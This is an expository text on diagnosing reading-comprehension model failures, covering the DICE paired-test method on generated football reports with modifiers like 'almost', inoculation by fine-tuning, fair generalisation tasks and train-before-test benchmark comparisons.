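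The shorter formula needs only a pair of passages, and other researchers have used the same logic. Ravichander and colleagues started with the questions that their best model had answered correctly for the original passage. When changing what the negation applied to also changed the answer, the model was right on 63.2 per cent of these questions.

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) applied a similar filter to current models. They asked pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?", and kept the pairs where the model answered the original question correctly. A negated question has many correct answers, so they measured how often the model changed its answer. On average, Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 60.3 per cent of the remaining pairs. It had answered only 54.3 per cent of the original questions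 correctly, so the filter removed nearly half of the pairs.

### What the inference assumes

A tester who blames the modification for a wrong answer must first assume that the model answered the baseline and the control correctly by reading the report, but a shortcut can also produce both answers. In the Daniel example, a model that always returns the first player in the passage answers "Daniel" for the baseline, which is correct. In the control, Daniel's sentence is gone and Collins comes first, so the model is right again. It then answers "Daniel" on the intervention, and DICE records a failure to process "almost", although the model never identified goals or compared distances. The mixture of questions reduces this problem, since the same rule will usually fail on "Who scored the last goal?", but doesn't remove it from every item.

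The method also requires that the edit change nothing else that matters. An inserted expression makes the sentence longer, and some insertions also change the verb, as when "curled in" becomes "couldn't curl in". Others are awkward, such as "wouldn't find the opportunity to curl in". A model might fail because the sentence is odd or hard to parse, even if it handles the same kind of negation in plainer wording.

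Grammar tests provide some evidence about the effect of length. Words like "ever" usually need a negative word earlier in the sentence, so a tester can make a sentence ungrammatical by deleting the negative word, which shortens the sentence, or by replacing it with another word of the same length. *BLiMPPI* (2026) compares the two methods in seven languages and finds no sign that the difference in length distorts the results for transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT. Simpler statistical models were more sensitive to it.

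Awkward wording may be a more serious problem. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) examines tests of whether a model has memorised a text, which compare the original with a slightly edited copy. Models gave Jane Austen's phrase "quite a week" a higher probability than the edited "rather a week". Memorisation could explain this, but Austen's word also suits the sentence better, so a model that knows English well would favour it even without having memorised the text. In a reading test, a difference in scores between two versions of a passage could likewise come from how natural the wording is.

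Ravichander and colleagues looked for such side effects in their own edits. They trained a BERT model to identify the type of edit from the passage alone, and it was right 34.4 per cent of the time, little better than chance. The edited paragraphs were also about as predictable to a language model as the originals. A more direct test used edits that changed what the negation applied to but left the correct answer the same. The best model stayed right on 91.0 per cent of the questions it had answered correctly before, so the rewording itself did limited damage. The equivalent check for "almost" is to put the word where it doesn't cancel the goal, as in "a goal from almost 26 metres".

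The versions of a football report also differ in a way unrelated to the meaning of "almost". The intervention contains a sentence about Daniel that resembles the question but doesn't answer it, while the control has no such sentence. Jia and Liang's experiments showed that such irrelevant sentences can mislead models even without negation. A fourth version could test for this by replacing Daniel's goal with an unrelated event, such as a foul she committed 26 metres from goal. If a model failed that version too, its problem would be distraction in general and not the modification.

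Schlegel and colleagues state in the 2024 paper that DICE implicitly assumes that errors from domain shift and errors from the modification occur independently. Under this assumption, a model's ability to process "almost" should not depend on how unfamiliar the surrounding text is. The assumption could fail if a model handles "almost scored" but not "almost curled in" because it has rarely encountered "curled in". The model might still get the baseline right with the help of the word "goal", and get the control right too. Its error on the intervention would then come from the unfamiliar verb and the modification together, but DICE would attribute all of it to the modification. To find out how often this happens, a tester could make the same modifications in a second kind of text, such as encyclopedia articles, and check whether each model's DICE score stays about the same.

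## What did the football-report experiment find?

Schlegel and colleagues tested 48 models from 2017 to 2020 on their football reports and found that both causes of failure were common. For example, the SQuAD-trained BERT model got only 19 per cent of the baselines right, so it would have failed most of the modified reports however it handled "almost". The modifications also caused failures. In the main experiment, when this model got both the baseline and the control right, it got the intervention right only 13 per cent of the time.

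### How a program writes a match report

Football suits the method because many kinds of question about a match have definite answers. Some require finding an event by its order in the match, such as "Who scored the last goal?" Others require comparing distances or relating two events, as in "Who scored before X was fouled?" Each answer is either a player's name or a number, such as the time or distance of a goal.

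The program's list of events must fit a content plan, which sets the conditions for each kind of question. In the Naomi Daniel example, player 4 scores from 26 metres and player 2 scores from 23 metres, with player 4's goal marked for "almost". This list determines both correct answers before the program writes any sentences.

Next, the program turns each event into a sentence by picking a template and filling its slots with wording from the grammar. The template for Daniel's goal has slots for an opening phrase, the player, the modification, a verb and the distance. The program fills the modification slot only in the intervention. A phrase like "from 26 metres away" can go in any sentence, but "After the kickoff" can only open the first sentence of a report, and later sentences need an opening such as "Then".

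Inventing the match keeps the rest of the report consistent with these answers. If someone inserted "almost" into a real report, a later sentence might still give the score as 2–0 or describe the celebrations, and the passage would contradict itself. The result of a real match might also appear in a model's pre-training data, so the model could answer without using the report.

The challenge set has 4,200 items, each with a baseline, an intervention and a control. A full report has six sentences. Reports average 174 words and contain about 11 names and 7 numbers that a model could return as answers. No report uses the same template twice. The grammar can express a particular event in about 780,000 ways, though all of them build on the same 25 templates.

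### The models and the comparisons

The researchers trained models on four datasets: SQuAD, HotpotQA, DROP and NewsQA. NewsQA consists of questions about news articles that the question writers had not seen. From DROP and NewsQA, the researchers kept only questions whose answer is a continuous span of the passage.

The researchers used twelve model configurations. The oldest was BiDAF, and the other eleven were different sizes of four pre-trained networks. BERT and RoBERTa, a version of BERT pre-trained for longer on more text, came in two sizes each. ALBERT, in four sizes, reuses the same parameters in all its layers. T5, in three sizes, writes out its answer instead of marking a span. They trained each configuration on each dataset, which gave 48 models. They also trained one ALBERT model on a mixture of 22,500 questions from each dataset, to see whether more varied training helps.

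The researchers compared these scores with several others. One program picked a name or number from the report at random, and another picked at random among answers of the right type, such as names for "who" questions. Crowdworkers answered 100 of the intervention items. The researchers also trained a BERT model on the football reports themselves, using 12,000 baselines and 12,000 interventions written from different templates than the test reports. They trained two more BERT models the same way, but hid the questions from one and most of the words in the reports from the other.

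### Scores on the challenge set

The table gives the DICE scores from Schlegel and colleagues, as percentages of the items on which each model answered both the baseline and the control correctly.

| Model | SQuAD | HotpotQA | NewsQA | DROP | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 12 | 4 | 13 | 18 | 11 |
| BERT-base | 13 | 17 | 13 | 10 | 13 |
| BERT-large | 15 | 14 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| RoBERTa-base | 8 | 17 | 14 | 20 | 15 |
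| RoBERTa-large | 16 | 21 | 15 | 20 | 18 |
| ALBERT-base | 10 | 17 | 11 | 18 | 14 |
| ALBERT-large | 18 | 12 | 17 | 18 | 16 |
| ALBERT-xl | 19 | 21 | 29 | 40 | 27 |
| ALBERT-xxl | 29 | 29 | 25 | 23 | 27 |
| T5-small | 13 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| T5-base | 16 | 20 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
| T5-large | 21 | 29 | 16 | 8 | 20 |

The overall average was 19. It pools the items from all the models, so a model that passed more baselines and controls counts for more. The unweighted average of the 48 scores is about 17.

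The program that picked any name or number at random had a DICE score of 5. The one that picked an answer of the right type got 14 per cent of the interventions right. If its guesses on the three versions were independent, its DICE score would also be about 14, which is higher than many of the trained models' scores. However, the trained models' wrong answers show that they were not guessing.

People got 87 per cent of the interventions right, with a margin of error of 7 points. Schlegel and colleagues treat this as a worst-case estimate of the human DICE score, assuming that people would have answered every baseline and control correctly. The score could be lower, because people might have failed some baselines whose interventions they got right, and DICE would discard those successes. But the gap between people and models is far too wide for this to matter.

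The BERT model trained on football reports answered 81 per cent of the baselines, 79 per cent of the interventions and 76 per cent of the controls correctly. Its DICE score was 98, which means that the modifications caused almost none of its errors. A BERT network can therefore learn the task, and inconsistent answers in the challenge set can't explain the other models' low scores.

Most scores in the table have a margin of error of 2 to 4 points, but BiDAF's score of 18 after training on DROP has one of 12. The margin depends on the number of items, n, that a score is based on:

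margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

BiDAF's score of 18 has a margin of error of 12 points, which corresponds to about 40 items. BiDAF passed the baseline and the control on only that many of the 4,200 items, so we can learn very little from its score. ALBERT-xl's score of 40 has a margin of 3 points, which corresponds to about 1,000 items.

These margins don't account for variation between training runs. The same network can learn somewhat different behaviour from different random starting values, and the researchers trained each model with one fixed random seed. This matters most for ALBERT-xl's score of 40, which is far above the others. ALBERT-xxl, a larger network of the same design, scored only 23 after training on the same data.

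### Larger models and different training data

Size was the best predictor of a high score. Among the pre-trained networks, the rank correlation between size and average DICE was 0.93, where 1 means identical rankings. The researchers counted ALBERT's shared parameters once for each layer that used them. The pattern also holds within each family of networks. For example, T5's average rose from 10 to 16 to 20 as size increased, and ALBERT's rose from 14 to 16 to 27 before levelling off. Size therefore seems to matter independently of design, though even the largest of these models got most of the interventions wrong.

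In-distribution scores barely reflected the improvement. Among the models trained on SQuAD, ALBERT-base scored 90.3 F1 on SQuAD's own development questions and ALBERT-xxl scored 94.4, while their DICE scores were 10 and 29. Schlegel and colleagues suggest that easy questions inflate the lower scores on such datasets, so a few points near the top can represent a large gain on difficult material.

The choice of training data had a weaker effect. Models trained on HotpotQA averaged 20, as did those trained on DROP, compared with 18 for SQuAD and 17 for NewsQA. The researchers suggest that practice in combining facts or doing arithmetic helps models tell similar sentences apart. The evidence for DROP is thin, however. Models trained on it beat the corresponding SQuAD models in six of the twelve configurations, lost in five and tied in one. Without ALBERT-xl, the plain averages are 16.0 for DROP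 and 15.5 for SQuAD.

That near tie is informative because DROP contains the material most like the football reports. To build *DROP*, Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019) looked for Wikipedia passages with a sequence of events and many numbers, and found summaries of American football games especially suitable. One such passage, reproduced in *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?* (2019), describes a 91-yard touchdown pass to Chaz Schilens and several shorter scores. One of its questions is "Who caught the longest touchdown?", which is almost the same task as finding the scorer of the farthest goal. If DICE mainly measured familiarity with match reports, models trained on DROP should have had a clear advantage, but only ALBERT-xl did. This is some evidence that the DICE score is domain-independent, as its name implies, although touchdowns and goals involve different vocabulary and only part of DROP is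 about sport.

Mixing the datasets did not help either. ALBERT-xl scored 20 after training on the mixture, compared with an average of 27 when trained on each dataset separately. Much of that gap comes from the exceptional score of 40 after training on DROP, and the mixed model did about as well as the ones trained on SQuAD (19) and HotpotQA (21). It also scored within 2 F1 points of the separately trained models on each dataset's own questions, so it had learned all four tasks without getting better at handling the modifications. This fits the idea that models can't learn that skill from any of the four datasets.

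### Which modifications were hardest

The inserted expressions belong to six types. The table gives an example of each type and its average DICE score across all the models, as reported in Schlegel's thesis, *Emerging Evaluation Paradigms in Natural Language Understanding*.

| Type | Example | Average DICE |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit negation | didn't succeed in curling in | 26 |
| Negated polarity-preserving expression | wouldn't find the opportunity to curl in | 23 |
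| Modal negation | couldn't curl in | 20 |
| Implicit negation | was prevented from curling in | 20 |
| Polarity-reversing expression | lacked the nerve to curl in | 18 |
| Adverbial modification | almost curled in | 14 |

"Polarity" is whether a sentence presents an event as having happened. Finding the opportunity to do something usually implies doing it, so the phrase preserves the polarity until "wouldn't" negates it. Lacking the nerve to do something implies not doing it, even without the word "not".

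The three types containing "n't" average 23, and the other three average about 17. Models may therefore have picked up some general signal from negative words while missing expressions that cancel an event less explicitly. Schlegel and colleagues add that "almost" is more nuanced than "didn't" because it also expresses how close something came to happening.

Long or awkward inserted wording may cause some of the models' errors, but it can't explain the order of these scores. "Wouldn't find the opportunity to curl in" is the clumsiest example in the table and adds the most words, yet its type is the second easiest. The hardest type is the one illustrated by "almost curled in", which is natural English and adds a single word.

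The average DICE score fell with the number of modifications in a report, from 23 with one to 19 with two and 16 with three. Schlegel and colleagues attribute this to the greater number of sentences that a model has to discard. The decline is much smaller than it would be if models handled each modification independently. A 23 per cent chance of handling each one would then give only about a 1 per cent chance of handling all three (0.23³ ≈ 0.01). The successes must therefore be concentrated in certain models or items, and some may also come from rules that the modifications don't affect, such as always naming the last scorer.

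### What the models answered instead

If a model fails because an unfamiliar expression disrupts its reading of the sentence, its wrong answers should vary, but if it fails because it ignores the expression, it should repeat its answer to the baseline.

Schlegel and colleagues examined the items on which a model got the baseline and control right but the intervention wrong. In 82 per cent of these failures, the model repeated its baseline answer, for example by still naming Naomi Daniel when she had only "almost" scored. With about 11 names in a report, a model picking wrong names at random would repeat the baseline answer roughly one time in ten. The researchers conclude that models tend to ignore the modifications rather than get confused by them.

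The 82 per cent figure rules out confusion as the main cause, but it doesn't show whether the model reads carefully but overlooks "almost" or relies on a shortcut. Always picking the first player, for example, would produce the same pattern.

Welbl, Minervini and colleagues found similar behaviour when they changed the question instead of the passage. In *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, they searched for meaningful changes to a question after which a model wrongly kept its original answer and gave it an even higher probability than before. Their results show that the problem is not limited to generated football reports. Because they deliberately searched for failures, the results don't show how often models ignore changes chosen without regard to the models' weaknesses.

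### One case in 647

The models might have ignored "almost" because they had rarely encountered it. To check this, Schlegel and colleagues counted the adverbial expressions in the training passages. These expressions appeared in 5 per cent of the passages in SQuAD and DROP, 14 per cent in HotpotQA and 22 per cent in NewsQA. The models had also been pre-trained on much more text, so the words were not new to them.

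What the training data lacked was questions whose answers depended on these words. The researchers took 100 passages from each dataset in which "almost", "nearly" or "all but" appeared within 100 characters of an answer. These passages came with 647 questions. For each one, Schlegel removed the expression and judged whether the correct answer would change. The thesis gives the full results:

| Effect of the expression | Questions |
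|---|---|
| Removing it changes the answer | 1 |
| Removing it makes no difference | 522 |
| It is part of the question or the answer | 61 |
| The reference answer wrongly ignores it | 27 |
| The match was a mistake | 36 |

The mistaken matches included "all but" in the sense of "all except". A second person labelled a fifth of the passages and agreed closely with the first (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.82). They disagreed only over whether some expressions made no difference or were mistaken matches, which did not affect the count of one.

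This result offers a simple explanation for the failures. A model that ignores "almost" scores nearly as well on these datasets, so fine-tuning does little to teach it to take the word into account. In 27 cases, training even rewards the error, as when a passage says "nearly half", the question asks for a fraction, and the reference answer is "half". A model could have learned much about "almost" in pre-training and still not use that knowledge to choose an answer.

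The search covered only the adverbial type, which was the hardest. Ordinary negation is a little more common. In the thesis's separate analysis of six reading-comprehension datasets, negation affected the answer in 4 per cent of the sampled DROP questions and 2 per cent of those from HotpotQA, but in none from NewsQA. That may be one reason models did better with "didn't" than with "almost". The search also doesn't prove that the missing examples caused the failures. To test that, researchers would need to add such examples to the training data and check whether models learn to process the words or only learn a new shortcut.

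### Regularities in the invented reports

Text built from 25 templates is bound to be repetitive, so Schlegel and colleagues compared 200 generated reports with 188 human-written summaries of National Football League games from DROP. They measured the overlap between two passages by dividing the number of distinct words they share by the number of distinct words in the two together. The average was 0.22 for the generated reports and 0.16 for the NFL summaries, so the generated reports are more repetitive, but not drastically.

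For naturalness, they combined four measures that earlier research had linked to human ratings of essays. The generated reports scored 0.65 and the NFL summaries 0.68. In their 2024 paper, Schlegel and colleagues break this comparison down:

| Measure | Better if | Generated | NFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of neighbouring sentences | higher | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Distinct words as a share of all words | lower | 0.72 | 0.66 |
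| Verbs shared by neighbouring sentences | lower | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Pronouns relative to nouns | lower | 0.07 | 0.05 |

These measures are crude. None would detect that "lacked the nerve to curl in a goal" is odd, and a passage could score well without making sense. The 2024 paper points out that NFL summaries often include background that isn't part of the match, such as a team returning home after a win. Every sentence in the generated reports describes an event, so models get no practice at ignoring irrelevant background, and a DICE score may not carry over to reports that contain it.

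Regularities in how the program arranges events are a greater concern for the BERT model trained on football reports, because it might have learned where the program tends to put the answer. The two BERT models with restricted input measure how much a model can gain this way. One received meaningless symbols in place of the words of the question, and the other received them in place of all the words of the report except the names and numbers that could be answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

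| | Baseline | Intervention | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on full reports and questions | 81 | 79 | 76 |
| Question hidden | 20 | 28 | 26 |
| Report hidden except names and numbers | 29 | 5 | 1 |
| Random answer of the right type | 14 | 14 | 26 |
| Random name or number | 6 | 5 | 8 |

With the question hidden, the model got 28 per cent of the interventions right, twice as many as the program that guessed among answers of the right type, even though the model didn't know whether the question asked for a player or a distance. This is probably because modifications appear only in events that matter to the question, so an expression like "almost" shows which part of the report to look at.

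With most of the report hidden, the model got 29 per cent of the baselines right. The order of the names and numbers evidently carries some information, for example when the question asks who scored first. But the model did no better on the interventions than picking a name or number at random. Once the words are hidden, a baseline and its intervention look nearly the same, so a model that has learned to give the baseline answer will usually get the intervention wrong.

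These patterns account for only part of the fully trained model's 79 per cent on the interventions. The 48 models in the main experiment had never trained on the generated reports, so they couldn't have learned the patterns from them. For those models, a pattern matters only if it matches a shortcut from their own training data, such as taking the first name in the passage.

The restricted inputs can't reveal a shortcut that uses both the question and the words of the report. For instance, a model could learn to skip every sentence containing "almost" or "couldn't" and answer from the rest. It would get the interventions right for the same reason it gets the controls right, and could reach a DICE score of 98 without distinguishing a goal that a player almost scored from one scored from almost 26 metres.

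## Can extra training on challenge examples reveal why a model failed?

If models ignore "almost" because their training data gave them no practice with it, extra training on examples that do should stop the failures. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) turned this idea into a general method for finding out why a challenge set is hard. The name compares training a model on challenge examples to giving a patient a small dose of a pathogen.

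### The method and its three outcomes

The tester takes a model trained on an ordinary dataset and measures its score on that dataset's test set and on the challenge set. The tester then trains the model further on a small number of challenge examples, at most 1,000 in these experiments. Training stops when the score on the original dataset's development questions has not improved for five passes through the challenge examples. Finally, the tester measures both scores again, using challenge examples left out of the training.

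| Challenge score | Original score | Interpretation by Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rises to about the original level | Stays the same | The original training data lacked examples of this kind |
| Stays low | Stays the same | This type of model has a basic weakness |
| Rises or stays low | Falls | The two datasets conflict in some way |

Liu and colleagues applied the method to six challenge sets. Five are for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. For these they used two networks, ESIM and the decomposable attention model, both trained on MultiNLI, a large dataset for the task. For the sixth, Jia and Liang's adversarial version of SQuAD, they used BiDAF and a similar network called QANet.

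| Challenge set | What is unusual about its items | Effect of the extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" added to the hypothesis | ESIM closes over 90% of the gap with 100 examples |
| Negation | "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis | ESIM closes over 90% of the gap with 100 examples |
| Spelling errors | A misspelt word | Little change |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" added five times to the premise | Little change |
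| Numerical reasoning | The answer depends on comparing quantities | Gap closes, but the original score falls |
| Adversarial SQuAD | A misleading sentence at the end of the passage | BiDAF closes over 60% of the gap with 400 examples, but its original score falls by 7% |

One hundred examples are less than 0.03 per cent of MultiNLI's training data. A weakness that disappears after so little training probably comes from a gap in the original data, as Liu and colleagues conclude. However, the result for the negation set is weak evidence of how well a model handles negation. The added phrase "and false is not true" has no effect on the correct answer, so a model can pass by learning to ignore those five words at the end of a sentence, without working out what a "not" elsewhere in the sentence applies to.

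The sets that stayed hard are more difficult to interpret. A version of ESIM that received individual letters as well as whole words improved just as little on the spelling errors, so the failure doesn't seem to come simply from treating each word as a unit and not recognising misspelt ones. On length mismatch, ESIM had only 2.5 points to recover. A gap that remains after 1,000 examples might close after 10,000, so the method can show that a weakness is hard to fix, but not that it is permanent.

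### Three rules that need no arithmetic

The numerical reasoning set looked like a success at first. ESIM closed the whole gap with 100 examples and the decomposable attention model with 750, although the set's makers had concluded from the same kind of model that it couldn't reason about numbers. Liu and colleagues doubted that a network could learn arithmetic from so few sentences, and they looked for an easier way to get the answers. They found three rules:

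| Rule | Items covered | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer "contradiction" | 1,235 | 1,235 |
| If the hypothesis contains one of these phrases, answer "neutral" | 2,664 | 2,532 |
| If only the premise contains one, answer "entailment" | 3,697 | 2,466 |
| Total | 7,596 | 6,233 (82%) |

Each of the three labels is correct for a third of the items, so always guessing the same label would score 33 per cent. The rules reach 82 per cent without using any numbers, but they fail when the label depends on the quantities. For example, "Tim has less than 750 pounds of cement" follows from "Tim has 350 pounds of cement", but the rules label the pair "neutral" because the hypothesis contains "less than".

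Such rules could also explain why the original scores fell, since "less than" does not reliably signal a neutral pair in ordinary sentences. Liu and colleagues suggest that when a model learns a challenge set easily but its score on the original test set drops, the challenge set probably covers only a narrow part of the phenomenon. For adversarial SQuAD, they suspected that BiDAF had learned to skip the last sentence of each passage, where the misleading sentence always appears.

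Chen and Tanrikulu (2024), in *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, tested that suspicion with a small version of ELECTRA, a pre-trained network. They trained it on 700 examples from adversarial SQuAD, then tested it on the full set and on a copy with the sentences of each passage in random order. F1 rose by 10.3 points on the original order (from 71.0 to 81.3) but by only 4.9 on the random order (from 69.1 to 73.9). About half of the gain therefore seems to have depended on where the misleading sentence was. The true share could be larger, because the test set included the 700 training examples and the model may have memorised some of their answers.

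They also tried choosing the 500 training examples on which the model's performance had varied most during an earlier round of training. This raised F1 by 12.4 points on the original order and 7.0 on the random one. The better examples increased both gains, but much of the improvement still disappeared when the sentences were in random order.

### Learning the phenomenon or the dataset

Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Diversify Your Datasets*, argue that this problem affects inoculation in general. The extra training examples and the test examples come from the same challenge set, so a model can score well by learning that set's regularities. A high score then doesn't show whether the model has learned the phenomenon the set is meant to test. Their solution is to make the training and test examples differ in one respect at a time.

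They studied two phenomena using a BERT model trained on MultiNLI. One was the dative alternation, in which "I baked him a cake" means the same as "I baked a cake for him". The other was comparison of numbers with "more than" and "less than". To get varied but controlled material, they replaced parts of MultiNLI sentences with blanks and paid crowdworkers to fill each blank in several ways. A program then combined the fillings and generated matching hypotheses, producing about 91,000 dative pairs and 602,000 numerical ones.

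Before any extra training, BERT scored 84.7 per cent on MultiNLI's own development questions, 50.8 per cent on the dative pairs and 39.8 per cent on the numerical pairs. On the dative pairs it answered "entailment" almost every time, so it got 99.9 per cent of the true entailments right and only 2.3 per cent of the contradictions. One of these contradictions pairs a promise to lend Italy some land with a promise, in nearly the same words, to lend Italy itself.

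Ordinary inoculation appeared to fix both failures. After 4,000 dative examples, accuracy on the contradictions was about 90 per cent. The numerical pairs took about 10,000 examples, and accuracy was nearly perfect after 100,000. By the criteria of Liu and colleagues, the model failed because both phenomena were missing from MultiNLI. A tester who had stopped at 1,000 numerical examples might have blamed the model instead.

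The controlled tests reversed the earlier conclusion about numbers. Rozen and colleagues trained the model on pairs with numbers from 30 to 49, then tested it on the same sentence templates with numbers from 60 to 79 or from 200 to 299. Accuracy levelled off below 70 per cent, even with 20,000 training examples. It was much higher when the test numbers came from the training range. The researchers conclude that the model had mostly memorised which particular numbers are larger than which others. More complex sentences made little difference, at most 3.2 points after 3,000 training examples.

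For the dative alternation, by contrast, the model coped well with verbs that weren't in the extra training, but training on short, simple sentences prepared it poorly for long, complex ones. A single inoculation score would have hidden both limits. Testers also have to guess in advance which kind of variation will matter, because a model that passes with new verbs can still fail with new sentence structures.

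### Retraining on the football reports

Schlegel and colleagues used inoculation in their 2024 follow-up to the football study. They trained a RoBERTa-base model on SQuAD's training data mixed with generated reports. They repeated each training run with three random seeds and tested each model on five versions of the challenge set. The DICE scores use the shorter formula, without the control.

| Training data | SQuAD F1 | DICE |
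|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 90.4 | 11 |
| SQuAD + 1,000 baselines | 90.6 | 9 |
| SQuAD + 1,000 interventions | 90.6 | 92 |
| SQuAD + 500 of each | 90.6 | 87 |

Training on a thousand modified reports raised the DICE score from 11 to 92 without lowering the SQuAD score. Under Liu and colleagues' interpretation, this means that SQuAD lacked suitable examples and that the network itself is sound. However, the SQuAD score may have held steady partly because Schlegel and colleagues trained on the original data and the challenge examples together. Liu and colleagues trained on the challenge examples afterward, which can make a network lose some of what it learned earlier.

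Adding only baselines to the training data gave the model practice with football reports but none with modifications, and DICE stayed at about 10. Schlegel and colleagues take this as evidence that errors from domain shift and errors from the modifications are approximately independent. The result shows that familiarity with match reports is not enough to make a model take "almost" into account. It is weaker evidence for independence in general, because every added baseline describes events that happened, so the model can answer correctly without checking whether an event was cancelled.

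The researchers also varied the number of modified training reports from 50 to 5,000. Between 500 and 1,000 were enough for a DICE score above 80, even when the test used kinds of question or numbers of modifications that were absent from the training reports. The exception was "almost" and similar adverbs, which the model handled worse after more training on reports that contained only other types of modification. The model therefore hadn't learned a general ability to recognise that an event didn't happen from expressions like "couldn't" and "was prevented from".

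To find out what models learn when the adverbs are included, Schlegel and colleagues made meaning-preserving modifications, moving the adverb so that it no longer cancels the goal. In the new items, a player scores "from almost 25 metres", and the answer stays the same. A reader who understands "almost" should find these items about as easy as the unmodified reports.

The models in this experiment were trained on SQuAD plus 500 baselines and 500 interventions. They answered 64 per cent of the baselines and 75 per cent of the interventions correctly, with a DICE score of 94. On the meaning-preserving items, they were right only 0.03 per cent of the time. The program that guessed a random name or number from the report got about 6 per cent of the baselines right, so random guessing can't explain such a low score, and the models must have been systematically rejecting the correct answer.

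Schlegel and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to disregard any sentence containing one of these words, a shortcut that a high DICE score can't rule out. A model following this rule will always discard the right answer when a goal is scored from "almost 25 metres". Before the extra training, models mostly ignored "almost" and counted goals that were not scored, whereas afterwards they ignored the whole sentence and left out goals that were scored.

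The researchers therefore advise against inoculating models with challenge sets at all, and recommend improving models through better architectures or training data from a different source. This is sensible for anyone who wants to use the challenge set as a test afterwards, since a model trained on its patterns can pass without the ability the set is supposed to measure. But the advice seems too strict for diagnosis, because inoculation followed by the meaning-preserving test revealed more about the models than either step could have alone.

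### When the training data leave the rule open

Ambiguous training data is another explanation for the 0.03 per cent result, and it doesn't require any defect in the network. In every training report, "almost" came before the verb and cancelled the event, so the reports fit both the rule "almost before a verb cancels the event" and the rule "skip sentences with almost" equally well. The test then used items where the two rules give different answers.

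Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019), in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, argue that a test is fair only if the training data are enough to determine the correct generalisation. They define this precisely using a simple learner that works out the value of a statement from its smallest parts upwards. For each operation, the learner memorises the output for every input seen in training. A training set is fair if this learner then gets every test item right. To guarantee that, the training set must include every possible input to each operation.

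The example uses eight statements of logic. T and F stand for true and false, "not" reverses a value, and "same" leaves it unchanged. An if-then statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false.

| Used for | Statement | Value of the second part | Value of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | if T then same F | F | F |
| Training | if T then not F | T | T |
| Training | if F then not T | F | T |
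| Training | if F then same T | T | T |
| Testing | if T then not T | F | F |
| Testing | if T then same T | T | T |
| Testing | if F then not F | T | T |
| Testing | if F then same F | F | T |

None of the test statements occurs in training, but the learner can work out all of them because the four training statements include both inputs to "not", both inputs to "same" and all four combinations for "if-then". For example, it learns from "if F then not T" that "not T" is F, and from "if T then same F" that "if T then F" is F, so it can work out that "if T then not T" is F.

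Suppose that "if F then not T" is missing from the training set. The only remaining statement with "not" shows that "not F" is T. A learner could conclude that "not" reverses the value or that it always produces T, and the data fit both equally well. The two conclusions give different answers to "if T then not T", so a wrong answer to it would not be evidence about the learner's ability. The inoculated football models faced much the same ambiguity with "almost".

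Geiger and colleagues also built a large fair test from pairs of artificial sentences with words such as "every", "some" and "no". More than 10²⁶ different pairs are possible. They trained six kinds of network on 500,000 pairs and, to meet their own requirement, also gave the networks the correct relations between the smaller phrases. Four standard networks scored between 47 and 54 per cent on new pairs. One of them, an LSTM (a network that reads a sentence word by word), got 98 per cent of its training pairs right but only 53 per cent of the new ones. The other two networks, whose structure matched the corresponding parts of both sentences, scored 80 and 90 per cent on new pairs.

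These failures are more informative than those on an unfair test, because the data were known to be sufficient for at least one learner. They show that the standard networks lack a built-in assumption that meaning builds up step by step, and don't acquire it from 500,000 examples. They don't show that the LSTM ignored evidence, because any finite set of examples fits many rules, and the simple learner finds the intended one only because that assumption is part of its design.

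A failure on an unfair test is still evidence about what a model can do now. The football models didn't process "almost" correctly in every case where it affected the answer, so they lacked the capability. Someone who wants to extract facts from match reports has no reason to care whether training gave the models a chance to acquire it. But the failure is not evidence that the network couldn't acquire it. To test that, Schlegel and colleagues could have added reports with "from almost 25 metres" to the training data and tested the models on reports with "almost" in other positions.

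Fairness is harder to judge for a pre-trained network, because "almost" may have appeared many thousands of times in its pre-training text. Geiger and colleagues avoided this problem by using invented words and starting their networks from random values. Rozen and colleagues' number-range test is a borderline case. Pairs with numbers from 30 to 49 don't by themselves determine how to compare 212 with 250, but BERT's pre-training text may have contained enough numbers to do so.

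### What inoculation and paired tests each diagnose

Inoculation and paired testing measure different things, so the result of one can't be inferred from the result of the other. Paired testing leaves the model unchanged and tests whether unfamiliar text or the phenomenon caused a particular wrong answer. Inoculation changes the model by training it on a little more data, to test whether that removes the failures on average.

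In the earlier hypothetical example, Model A could follow many of the football reports but rarely handled the modification, while Model B failed mostly because the reports were unfamiliar. If a tester trains both on 1,000 modified reports, each practises reading football reports and handling modifications at the same time. Both might then score 90 per cent, and the tester would learn that training could fix their failures but not that the failures had different causes.

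A tester can recover some of that information by inoculating the model with only baselines, as Schlegel and colleagues did. If training on unmodified reports alone raises a model's score on the modified ones, its earlier failures came largely from domain shift. Model B should improve far more than Model A. This is also an easy way to approximate the target drop of Calderon and colleagues, which requires the score of a model trained on the new kind of text.

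Paired testing can't show whether a failure is easy to fix. A model with a DICE score of 11 might need 100 more examples or a different design. But paired testing doesn't change the model, so the tester can't accidentally teach it a new shortcut.

### Revealing an ability or teaching it

The question behind inoculation, why a model failed, matters more for large language models because pre-training may already have given them an ability that an ordinary test fails to bring out. Recent work distinguishes fine-tuning that elicits a capability the model already had from fine-tuning that teaches it a new one.

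Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue that one family of models can look better than another merely because it trained on more material resembling the test. To make comparisons fairer, they propose first fine-tuning every model on the same task data. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, did this with 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters and 24 benchmarks, including BoolQ. Without the extra training, the rankings from different benchmarks agreed only moderately, with an average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.52. This means that two benchmarks put a typical pair of models in the same order about 76 per cent of the time. With the extra training, the average correlation was 0.76, which corresponds to the same order about 88 per cent of the time.

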